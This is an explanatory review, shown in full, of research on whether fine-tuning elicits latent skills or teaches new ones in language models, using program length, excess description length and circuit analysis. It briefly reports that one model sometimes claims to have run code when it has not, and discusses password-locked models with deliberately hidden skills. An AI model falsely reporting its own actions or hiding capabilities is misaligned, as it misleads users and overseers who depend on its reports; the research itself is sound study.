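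The same method worked on a model in which nobody had planted the behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training the whole adapter. For two control behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. The experiments measure what models tend to do rather than what they can do, and Kane and colleagues don't give error rates. Five per cent of an adapter can also be more than a million parameters, which is plenty for teaching a new behaviour, so the small size of the addition wouldn't mean much without the comparison with controls.

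### Why a parameter count is not a bit count

The number of bits in an adapter depends on the precision of each parameter as well as the number of parameters. A single number with 10,000 decimal places can encode several pages of text. The thirteen parameters take 208 bits at 16 bits each, and would take 416 at 32 bits each. Morris and colleagues found that the higher precision gave better results even when they compared adapters of equal size in bytes.

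The choice of which parameters to change can also carry information. There are about 2 to the power of 2,700 ways to pick 100 parameters out of 7 billion, so a choice tailored to the task could contribute up to 2,700 bits, more than the 1,600 bits in the new values themselves. Picking the parameters at random avoids this, because a short seed specifies the whole choice.

Parameter counts can also overstate how much fine-tuning adds. Full fine-tuning changes billions of weights, but Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the changes can be stored in about one bit per weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that even this figure is too high. Their GSM8K training data come to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and SmolLM3 has 3 × 10⁹ weights. Anyone with the base model, the data and the training script can recompute every change, so the fine-tuning added at most about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

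### The critics of superficial alignment

Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed their measure to settle the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim from *LIMA* that models learn nearly everything in pretraining. They restate the hypothesis to mean that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that fine-tuning on a few examples isn't enough. Accuracy in mathematics, coding and other tasks kept rising with more examples, following a power law. When Llama-3-8B was trained to solve GSM8K problems in a set format, its formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but its reasoning errors kept falling. A version trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems scored 46.5%, while a version trained on *LIMA*'s 1,000 chat examples scored 14.7%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge,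 preferred the chat version's answers in 84.4% of comparisons on the same problems. This weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which relied heavily on such preferences.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute a similar objection to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert describes post-training as elicitation but rejects the hypothesis because post-training does much more than change a model's tone. Long chains of reasoning, for example, change a model's style and also what it gets right.

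The reply to both is that a task's complexity depends on the target score δ. A short program may be enough to reach 72% while reaching 90% takes a much longer one, so a model can improve slowly even if it already contains most of the information needed for the lower score. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a skill as simply present or absent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute because it doesn't specify how high the score must be or how short the program.

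A second experiment in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* is a clearer case of teaching. It used 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data end. After fine-tuning on the events, the model answered 65% of direct questions about them correctly, up from 8%. A version first trained on two-step reasoning improved from 32% to 81% on the direct questions, and from 27% to 55% on questions that combined a new fact with an older one, such as who the father of the year's most-streamed singer is. Some answers must have been guessable, given the 32% before any training on the events, but the others had to come from the new data.

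A hundred such facts, however, would take only about 1,000 bits in total if the model initially gave each correct answer a probability of one in a thousand. That is less than a quarter of the length of the program that got Olmo3-32B to do school mathematics. Like the phone number, these facts show that a short addition can consist entirely of newly taught information.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge by where the network changes. They retrained only the output layer, which converts the network's final internal state into token scores, to imitate a fully post-trained model. For Llama 2, this removed unsafe answers on their tests as completely as full post-training had, but recovered an average of only 58% of the gain on GSM8K math problems. In one solution, the modified model set out the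 right steps but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. They conclude that reasoning needs deeper changes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same restriction to Olmo3-7B, and it led to long programs and poor scores. The output layer of the smaller Llama 2 model has about 131 million numbers, so a change confined to an output layer can still be long. They also see no reason why a model's existing knowledge should be available only to its last layer. This is a good answer if the issue is how much information post-training adds, but it doesn't settle whether improved reasoning depends on changes in earlier layers. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is useful evidence on that question of mechanism.

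### How far the lengths can be measured

No algorithm can calculate task complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish running. The experiments therefore give only upper limits. Finding a 4,358-bit program proves that 4,358 bits are enough, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by storing a few examples together with a few trained weights, and couldn't. Their programs may already be close to the minimum, or that combination may just not work well.

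The complexity of a task without a model is even harder to determine. An upper limit is easy to find, because one can package any trained model with the program that adapts it. For Olmo3-32B, that comes to about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. But showing that the model contains a lot of information about school mathematics requires a lower limit, and nobody has proved that a short program couldn't do the task without the model. People believe I is large because nobody knows how to write such a program, which is good evidence but not a measurement. The proposal to use I when deciding whether to release a model's weights also lacks a proven lower limit.

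Measured complexity also depends on which libraries are available, because their code does not count toward the program's length. A theorem guarantees that switching to another programming system changes the complexity of any task by at most a fixed constant, but that constant could be large compared with 4,358 bits. If someone published a Python library that solved word problems, a one-line program could call it, and the measured complexity would drop sharply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can be abused in this way and say they avoided it.

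Program length also doesn't measure the search needed to find the program, and this omission matters more in practice. To find their 26 bytes, Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, and checked all 90,000 attempts against an answer key. The program length is the same for someone who already has the 26 bytes as for someone who would have to run a search like this. It also doesn't include how long the program takes to run.

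Vergara-Browne and colleagues publish the whole curve of score against the length of the addition instead of naming a cut-off, so evaluators have to choose their own, as they do with sampling budgets.

### Multiplication is too simple

The three invented networks expose an odd feature of the definition. With Python as the programming system, the line

a,_,b,_=input().split();print(int(a)*int(b))

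solves "7 ⊛ 6 =" and every problem like it. It has 44 characters, or 352 bits if the symbols take a byte each, and it doesn't use a network. So C(Tδ) for multiplication is at most 352 bits, and no network can contain more information about multiplication than that.

This handles Untaught well. The sentence that makes it multiply is about as long as the complete Python program, so the network gets little or no credit for the skill. But Locked also gets little or no credit, although it could multiply before its developers hid the skill. Loading Locked and typing its password might take more code than multiplying directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restrict their version of the hypothesis to complex tasks, which excludes multiplication. But an evaluator may well want to know whether a network has a simple skill.

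The definition could require the network itself to produce the answers. Locked would then need a password or ten examples, and Untaught would need a sentence. But a short program could also make Untrained multiply, by generating 10 million solved problems with Python's multiplication operator and training the network on them. The program would stay short because a two-line loop can generate all the examples. To exclude this case, the definition would have to limit computing time as well as length.

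The definition works much better for a skill with no short rule, such as translating English into Finnish. Suppose Locked could do this before its developers hid the ability, Untaught was trained on English and Estonian but never on Finnish, and Untrained again has random weights. Locked needs only a password or a few examples. Untaught needs a Finnish vocabulary and whatever grammar differs from Estonian, which might take millions of bits. With Untrained, the programmer would have to write essentially the whole translation program. Locked therefore contains nearly all the information the task requires, and Untrained contains almost none. Untaught contains part of it, in proportion to how much its English and Estonian shorten the program.

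## Is a skill present if training adds only a few bits?

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that adds a skill to a network, but during fine-tuning we can record how well the network predicts each training answer just before it learns from that answer. Donoway and colleagues use this record to calculate excess description length (EDL), an estimate of how many bits of useful information the network gained from the answers. They expect EDL to be small relative to the improvement in performance when fine-tuning elicits a skill the network already has, and large relative to the improvement when it teaches a new one.

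### Loss as the length of a code

If a network gives an answer probability p, compressing that answer with the network takes −log₂ p bits. This is also the network's cross-entropy loss on the answer, the quantity that training reduces. An answer with a probability of 1 in 64 has a loss of 6 bits, and one with a probability of 71% has a loss of about half a bit.

Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with a story about two people. Alice has a set of training questions with their answers (labels), while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same base model and training program, and Alice wants Bob to have a copy of the model she has trained. She could send him its billions of weights, or she could send just the answers.

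Alice compresses the first answer using the base model's predictions. Bob decodes it with his copy, and both then train their copies on it. She compresses the second answer using the updated model, and so on. The two copies stay identical, so Bob can decode every answer, and the codes get shorter as the model improves. Their total length is

MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before the model trains on that example. MDL is short for minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, which prefers the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The method of coding one answer at a time is called prequential, from "predictive sequential". Further passes over the data add nothing to the total, since Bob already has the answers.

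Some of the bits Alice sends are no use for new questions. A worked solution can be phrased in many ways, for example, and no amount of training will let a model predict the exact wording. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test = Σ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test].

Here n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on examples it was not trained on. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss any setting of the weights could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, whereas computing EDL requires only a training log and a test set.

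### A fast run and a slow run

Suppose a network trains on ten examples. Its loss is 6 bits on the first, 1 bit on the second and 0.5 bits on each of the other eight, and its final test loss is also 0.5 bits per example. Sending the ten training answers takes 11 bits, and the final model would need 5 bits for ten new ones. EDL is the difference, 6 bits, of which 5.5 come from the first answer.

Suppose another network needs a thousand examples, and its loss falls evenly from 6 bits to 0.5. The average loss is 3.25 bits, so the answers take 3,250 bits to send. At the final loss, a thousand new answers would take 500 bits, and subtracting these leaves an EDL of about 2,750 bits. The two runs start and finish at the same loss, but EDL is over 450 times as large in the slower one.

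Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with dataset size. The table shows this for the two runs, assuming that training stops after the stated number of examples, the test loss matches the loss the next example would have had, and both losses stay at 0.5 bits once they reach it.

| Training examples | EDL per example, fast run | EDL per example, slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 bits | 0.006 bits |
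| 10 | 0.6 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 100 | 0.06 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.006 bits | 2.75 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the fast run, the model learns everything useful from the first two answers, so more examples only lower the average. In the slow run, a model that stops after ten examples is hardly better than the base model, so there is little difference between its early and final losses to add up. By the thousandth example, the early losses are far above the final one. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in the average as the mark of elicitation and an initial rise as the mark of teaching.

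The contrast depends on the size of the smallest dataset measured. If the loss in the fast run had fallen evenly over ten examples, EDL per example would have risen until the tenth, and an evaluator whose smallest dataset had 50 examples would have missed the rise.

### Causes of a high or low value

Random answers are a useful first check on EDL. Suppose every answer in the training and test data is one of four letters, drawn at random. Each answer takes 2 bits to send, so a thousand training answers take 2,000 bits. Each new answer still takes 2 bits to send with the final model, so EDL is zero even if the model has memorised all thousand training answers.

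The same can happen with real facts. In the medical experiment described earlier, fine-tuning taught a language model codes for hundreds of disease terms. If the model had begun by treating all 18,961 codes as equally likely, encoding each one would have taken about 14.2 bits, and the full set of 800 about 11,400. But knowing one term's code barely helps to predict another's, so the trained model would need about as many bits for 800 new terms, and EDL would be about zero. The model would still have learned a great deal, but EDL counts only what helps with new questions.

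A skill with many separate parts produces the rising pattern. Donoway and colleagues model it on the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets at random until they have every card in a set. Suppose a task has K equally common parts, and one example of a part is enough to learn it, which saves Δ bits on every later example of that part. After n examples, the network has still to meet a fraction of about exp(−n/K) of the parts. Each part it has met cost an extra Δ bits the first time, or KΔ(1 − exp(−n/K)) in total. The missing parts would add nΔ·exp(−n/K) to the cost of n new answers. Subtracting one from the other gives

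EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K) · exp(−n/K)].

With 100 parts worth 5 bits each, EDL per example is 0.23 bits after 10 examples and 1.32 bits after 100. It peaks at 1.49 bits after about 179 examples, when 83% of the parts have appeared in training, and falls to 0.5 bits after 1,000. It takes 519 examples on average for every part to appear, so EDL per example starts to fall well before then.

Early in this process, EDL underestimates what the network has learned. After ten examples, the network has learned nine or ten parts, each from a label that supplied 5 useful bits, for a total of about 48 bits. The total EDL is only 2.3 bits, because most test questions still involve parts that weren't in those examples.

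The model also shows that rising returns aren't unique to teaching. If a network already had 100 skills, each behind its own lock, and each example opened one lock, its EDL would follow exactly the same curve. The rise indicates that the task has many parts that have to be taught or unlocked separately.

The answer format can cause the opposite mistake. If every training answer has the form "The answer is 42", a network that normally prints only a number has to learn the extra words. It learns them within a few examples, so EDL per example drops quickly, as it does in elicitation, even if the network hasn't improved at the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the answer that matters, or teaching the format beforehand.

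EDL is also an average over the test data. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits, so an evaluator interested in a rarely used skill needs a test set devoted to that skill.

### How much can one label tell a network?

Donoway and colleagues argue that one label can give a network far more information about a task than the label contains. If the network assigns equal probability to m rules and an example eliminates all but one, its uncertainty falls by log₂ m bits. They claim that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be this large even when the label has low entropy, meaning that it takes few bits on average to encode.

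That can't be right, because mutual information is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y and H(Y | h) is what remains once the rule h is known. The last term is never negative, so the label can't provide more information about the rule than its own entropy. For a yes/no label, the limit is 1 bit.

A choice among 1,024 equally likely rules has 10 bits of uncertainty. If half of the rules predict "yes" for some question, either answer leaves 512 rules and removes exactly 1 bit. If only one rule predicts "yes", that answer identifies the correct rule and removes all 10 bits, but it comes up only once in 1,024 times. The other 1,023 times, the answer is "no", which eliminates one rule and removes about 0.001 bits. The average is 0.011 bits, far less than the 1 bit from an even split.

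A particular label can still have a long code. In the lopsided case, the network gave "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a "yes" takes 10 bits to send, and the EDL of that one example can also be 10 bits. The formal version of the claim in Donoway and colleagues' paper errs in the other direction here. It limits a single example to log₂ of the number of possible labels, or 1 bit, which holds on average but not for every label. Their main case also assumes that only one rule fits the label and that the same number of rules predict each possible label. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules, and then the two quantities they want to distinguish are equal.

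The intuition behind the claim is sound, though. Suppose a network can already add and multiply, and assigns the two operations equal probability when it sees the symbol ⊛. The example "7 ⊛ 6 = 42" provides the 1 bit needed to identify ⊛ as multiplication. The network's loss on each new ⊛ question then falls from 1 bit to zero, which saves a thousand bits over a thousand questions. One bit was enough because the network could already do both operations.

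Long answers can carry much more information than short ones. A one-letter answer to a question with four equally likely options carries 2 bits, while a 200-token worked solution at half a bit per token carries 100. This may be why the locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues needed more examples for multiple-choice questions. Since a single example can provide very different amounts of help, counting bits measures that help better than counting examples.

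### The experiments

Donoway and colleagues preview some results from experiments that the companion paper *Bits That Count* reports. According to the preview, they used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The last model's name suggests it was trained on simple children's stories, in which case it would know little arithmetic. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per answer token fell steadily with more data when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught one. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to near zero.

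*Bits That Count* also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits in one example can often bring a model to a large part of its maximum score.

Results like these could be circular. If researchers classify a task as elicitation because the model learned it quickly, it is no surprise that elicitation needs little information. They need independent evidence of what the model could do before training.

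In an intervention, the researchers first taught a network a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured its learning on a task that would otherwise have counted as teaching. According to the preview, the task now showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information needed to learn it fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also describes controlled experiments that causally link the patterns to what the model already knew, but its abstract and summary don't say how much the information needed fell.

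This is the best evidence for EDL, because the researchers knew where the skill came from and had a version of the network without it. The result supports the claim that a network has a low EDL for a skill it already knows. It is weaker support for inferring the skill from a low EDL, because related knowledge might lower EDL too. Teaching a network addition would probably lower its EDL for multiplication, and it would be useful to know by how much. If addition alone gave most of the reduction, a low EDL would be a sign of useful preparation and not necessarily of the skill itself.

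The reduction also depends on which network counts as the base model. Suppose someone saves the network in the slow run after 900 examples and measures EDL from there. The last 100 examples have an EDL of about 28 bits, compared with 2,750 for the whole run. The smaller figure is reasonable, since the network already has most of the skill by then, but an EDL figure means little without the exact starting point.

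### A puzzle about adapter size

The preview also describes a difference between elicitation and teaching that concerns adapters such as LoRA. An adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when the bits learned per parameter (EDL divided by the number of trainable parameters) exceed some threshold. Donoway and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and over 1 bit for teaching. For the rank-one adapter with 24,576 parameters described earlier, that means roughly 250 to 2,500 bits for elicitation and over 24,000 for teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that such limits reliably predict when LoRA will underperform.

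Teaching may break down because the adapter is full. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is the same order of magnitude as the threshold for teaching. But a full adapter can't explain why elicitation breaks down at a tenth or a hundredth of a bit per parameter, because a parameter that can hold 1 bit during teaching should be able to hold 1 bit during elicitation.

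A possible explanation comes from *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, where closing 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning took thousands of parameters or more. If an elicited skill needs 100 bits, spreading them over 1,000 to 10,000 parameters gives 0.1 to 0.01 bits per parameter, which matches the reported range. Elicitation may therefore need a minimum number of adjustable parameters, even though it stores little in them. This is a guess that depends on the assumed 100 bits, and Donoway and colleagues leave the cause of the thresholds as an open question.

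If the guess is right, the low threshold follows from the small number of bits, which the researchers had already measured, so it isn't independent evidence of elicitation.

### A definition or a detector?

A skill can't be defined as latent just because training brings it out with an EDL below some limit. EDL depends on choices about training, such as batch size, that are made after the network already has or lacks the skill, so the same network can have very different EDLs. Training programs usually update the weights only after each batch of examples. If the fast learner from earlier gets 32 examples in its first batch, the base model encodes all of them at 6 bits each. Its EDL is then 32 × 5.5, or 176 bits, compared with 6 bits when it trained on one example at a time. Lowering the learning rate can also raise the EDL.

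Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, since some procedures do extract information more efficiently, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. That works for comparing two networks. Basing a definition on the lowest EDL that any training procedure can achieve would remove the dependence but bring back the triviality objection. Alice and Bob both have the training program from the start, so its contents add no bits. A program that replaces all the weights with those of a trained multiplier after its first example would give every network an EDL of 5.5 bits. The definition therefore has to exclude programs that contain the skill, as the program-length definition did by counting the script.

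If EDL is measured using only standard training methods, a large value may reflect a poor search rather than a missing skill, because these methods can miss simple solutions. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw et al. (2026) devised a training objective that favoured a simple, general solution to an algorithmic task, but standard optimisers failed to find that solution from random weights.

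EDL also doesn't count the information in the questions, which Bob is given. If every question began with a definition of ⊛, the definition would add nothing to EDL, even if it made learning fast. A low EDL doesn't show that the information came from the base model either, since teaching the model a stranger's phone number would also give a low EDL.

Dividing EDL by the improvement in loss gives roughly the number of examples a network would have needed if it had stayed at its starting loss and then learned everything at once. Both runs lowered the loss by 5.5 bits per answer, so the ratio is 6/5.5, or about 1.1, for one and 2,750/5.5, or 500, for the other. This ratio is a refined version of a budget in training examples, and it raises the same difficulty about where to set the limit.

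A tiny EDL is also hard to measure when the answers are long. Suppose the losses on a thousand written solutions vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 bits, mostly because of wording. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 630 bits, which would hide an EDL of 6 bits. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty. *Requential Coding* proposes a different code that avoids using bits on unpredictable wording. The model being trained generates candidate examples, a teacher model selects among them, and the code records only the selections, which take bits only where the two models' predictions differ.

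The theory does not cover most of the argument about reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning has no fixed list of answers to encode. Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to reinforcement learning needs more work.

These problems matter less if we use EDL as evidence of a latent skill rather than as its definition, much as a doctor uses a high temperature as evidence of infection. A low EDL alongside a large improvement is good evidence that the base model supplied most of what was needed, when the training method is fixed and the experiment includes a shuffled-label control and a comparison network known to lack the skill.

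### The three networks

Suppose Locked, Untaught and Untrained all start with a loss of 12.5 bits per product, about the number of bits needed to pick one of 6,000 numbers. They need 10, 10,000 and 10 million examples respectively, and the loss falls evenly to 0.5 bits over those examples. The loss per example then averages 6 bits above its final value.

| Network | Examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|
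| Locked | 10 | 60 bits |
| Untaught | 10,000 | 60,000 bits |
| Untrained | 10 million | 60 million bits |

The result for Locked is convincing. Sixty bits can store only about five products, but after training on ten examples, the network solves 95% of the 8,100 two-digit problems. Untrained couldn't do this after training on the same examples.

EDL could misclassify Locked if the lock were hard to remove. If the developers had pushed the probability of each correct answer down to one in a billion, the first label alone would take about 30 bits to encode. If unlocking also took a million examples, Locked would look like a case of teaching.

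Untrained's EDL is too large to be an amount of knowledge. A complete table of the 8,100 products, at 12.5 bits each, takes about 101,000 bits, and Untrained's EDL is nearly 600 times that. Most of this EDL measures how slowly the model learned. The same thing can happen in a small adapter. The 13-number adapter from the school mathematics experiments holds 208 bits, but if someone trained an adapter of that size so gently that its loss followed the slow run's, its EDL would be 2,750 bits. Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as information absorbed into the parameters, but in these cases the parameters can't hold that much.

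Teaching Untaught to multiply with the ordinary × sign would make it very similar to Locked, so it would then need only a few examples to learn the ⊛ problems. The experiments used this intervention, and the change would be clear in the EDL. Without the intervention, Untaught's 60,000 bits are hard to interpret. They amount to more than half the information in the table of products, so the network may have memorised most of the answers, or it may have learned a rule slowly. The EDL could be the same in either case.

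## Can the network's internal circuits settle the question?

Untaught's scores and EDL don't show whether the network learned a rule for multiplying or memorised a table of products. To find out, researchers have to examine the computation that produces the answers. This leads to another definition, under which a skill was latent if the trained network performs it with circuits the base model already had, and taught if training had to build those circuits.

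In practice, circuits in two networks overlap by degrees, and the degree depends partly on how researchers look for them. This complicates the definition, which seems to need no arbitrary budget because two networks should either run the same circuit or not, however many samples or bits an evaluator allows.

### How researchers find a circuit

Given the text "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom threw the ball to", a language model should continue with "Anna". If the second sentence began with "Anna" instead, it should continue with "Tom". In activation patching, researchers run the model on both versions and save the output of every component, including each attention head. They then rerun the first version, replacing one head's output with the one saved from the second. If the model now prefers "Tom", that head affects the choice of name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit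 Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also explain path patching, which lets the replaced output reach only one chosen later component. Working backwards from the answer in this way shows which heads pass information to which.

Researchers then check whether the circuit works alone. They replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average over many prompts, which removes any information about the current prompt from those outputs. The circuit's faithfulness is its accuracy divided by the whole model's. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers can test whether the heads found in one also work alone in the other, or run both models on the same prompt and copy a head's output from one to the other.

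### One circuit before and after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used these methods to study entity tracking. Each prompt listed seven boxes and the object inside each, then asked what one box contained. They found 72 heads in Llama-7B that did the task as well as the whole model, and tested the same 72 in three fine-tuned versions.

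| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% at most. The heads also did the same jobs in every model. Some computed the position of the right box in the list, others passed that position on, and others retrieved the object there. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism.

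However, a search for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same kinds of work. Reuse could therefore be measured as nearly 100%, the share of the old circuit that survived in the new one, or as about 41%, the share of the new circuit that was old. Both accounts also fit the same network, depending on whether the circuit has to account for 88% of the network's performance or all of it.

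Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised Llama's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level, but those outputs already contain the object, which is the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot. This is better evidence about the base model because Llama's own heads still had to fetch the object, so it must have had working machinery for that step.

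Llama-7B already got 66% right, so its ability to track boxes was not in doubt. Skills that the base model doesn't show are harder to classify as latent or newly taught.

### A wrapper around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside a network when fine-tuning makes a skill disappear, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a network could get these strings right by counting the a's and adding one. Networks that had seen very little counting of b in pretraining failed on strings without this pattern, which suggests that they had learned to count the a's and add one.

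These networks had also become bad at counting a. But when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that skill and made them worse at counting b. A simple probe could still read the number of a's from their intermediate activations. Jain and colleagues call the removable part a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an intact skill.

The example also shows how the circuit definition can mislead. The fine-tuned network isn't counting b's, but it gets their number right by using circuits from pretraining, so the definition would seem to class counting b's as a latent capability. Before asking whether training reused old circuits for a skill, one has to check that the network has that skill on a wide enough range of inputs.

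Their experiment with short stories comes closer to the comparison between Locked and Untaught. They trained small language models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. Next, they trained these models to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another model, for the control and for one of the suppression methods that started from the same score as the control.

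| Training updates | Twists learned, then suppressed | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The model with the suppressed skill recovered faster, but the control wasn't starting from nothing, since it could already write stories. Relearning speed alone is another measure of effort. The pruning and the probes give better evidence about mechanism, but it has limits. Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper. In networks that Jain and colleagues compiled from a known program, a larger learning rate could change which letters the network attended to, provided the fine-tuning data didn't offer the shortcut.

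### Do reasoning models learn how or when?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested reuse by trying to build a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards the next token the trained model would have produced. In the hybrid, the base model writes the solution while the trained model runs alongside it. Whenever their next tokens differ, the trained model's activations determine which vector to add.

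If the hybrid does as well as the trained model, the base model presumably had the reasoning steps already. Nine pairs of models were tested. In two pairs that shared the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models when the training was reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was distillation from a stronger model.

| Test and training method | Base | Hybrid | Trained |
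|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| GSM8K, distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| MATH500, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| MATH500, distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

The verdicts thus differ even though the base model is the same and the final scores are nearly equal, so comparing scores could not have revealed the difference. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply be bad at capturing what distillation adds. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports the inference about reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the biggest gains came from selecting among reasoning patterns in the pretraining data, and no new patterns appeared. This also fits most of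 the evidence from repeated sampling.

The hybrid gets more help than its sparse steering suggests, though. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering a small share of the tokens carries too little information to supply correct answers. But a choice among 15 vectors carries up to 3.9 bits, so 50 such choices in a solution can carry nearly 200 bits, while a whole-number answer below 1,000 takes only 10. The vectors aren't designed to encode answers, and choosing them at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. More likely, the trained model helps by intervening exactly where the base model is about to write something different, since what the base model would have written there may often be a mistake.

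Even if the base model already contained all the steps, the judgement about when to use them came from the trained model. A student who can add, factorise and draw diagrams but never knows which to do next can't solve olympiad problems. Whether reasoning was latent therefore depends on whether that judgement is part of the skill, as it surely is in mathematics.

### Evidence of new circuits

Some studies report that post-training builds new mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits in Qwen models before and after training on mathematics. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the circuits, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, added few. The network's design fixes its total number of heads, so an "added" head is an existing one that has become important enough to pass the threshold for inclusion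 in the circuit.

The evidence that these heads do the reasoning is mixed. Park and colleagues found them by contrasting openings typical of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings typical of the base model. That contrast could pick out heads that respond to style. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, disabling the new heads lowered the score on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%, or by three problems out of 30. In a model with 7 billion weights, disabling the new heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%. Disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced all of the smaller model's scores to zero, so some of the heads it needs for mathematics are evidently needed for almost any task.

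In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues chose arithmetic tasks that the base models did badly, including multiplication, because earlier studies had mostly used tasks the base model could already do. They traced both the components of the circuits and the connections between them. During fine-tuning, the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. They describe the result as a new circuit, although most of its components came from the old one.

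Wang and colleagues also found circuits with high faithfulness in base models that mostly failed the tasks. This is possible because faithfulness compares a circuit with the model, not with the right answer. If a network answers 12 to every multiplication problem, a circuit that always prints 12 is perfectly faithful. To check that the circuits weren't arbitrary, they altered some of the problems and searched again. The circuits changed much less in a pretrained model than in one with random weights. So pretraining had given the model a stable way of processing arithmetic problems, but the model might only have been recognising numbers and operators without calculating anything.

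One can also compare what two models represent. A crosscoder learns a single list of features, such as the presence of false information, that explains the activations of both models:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)  and  h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat).

Here fⱼ measures how active feature j is on a given text, and each vector dⱼ is one model's representation of that feature. Constant terms are left out. If dⱼ(base) is zero, the feature seems to come from chat training.

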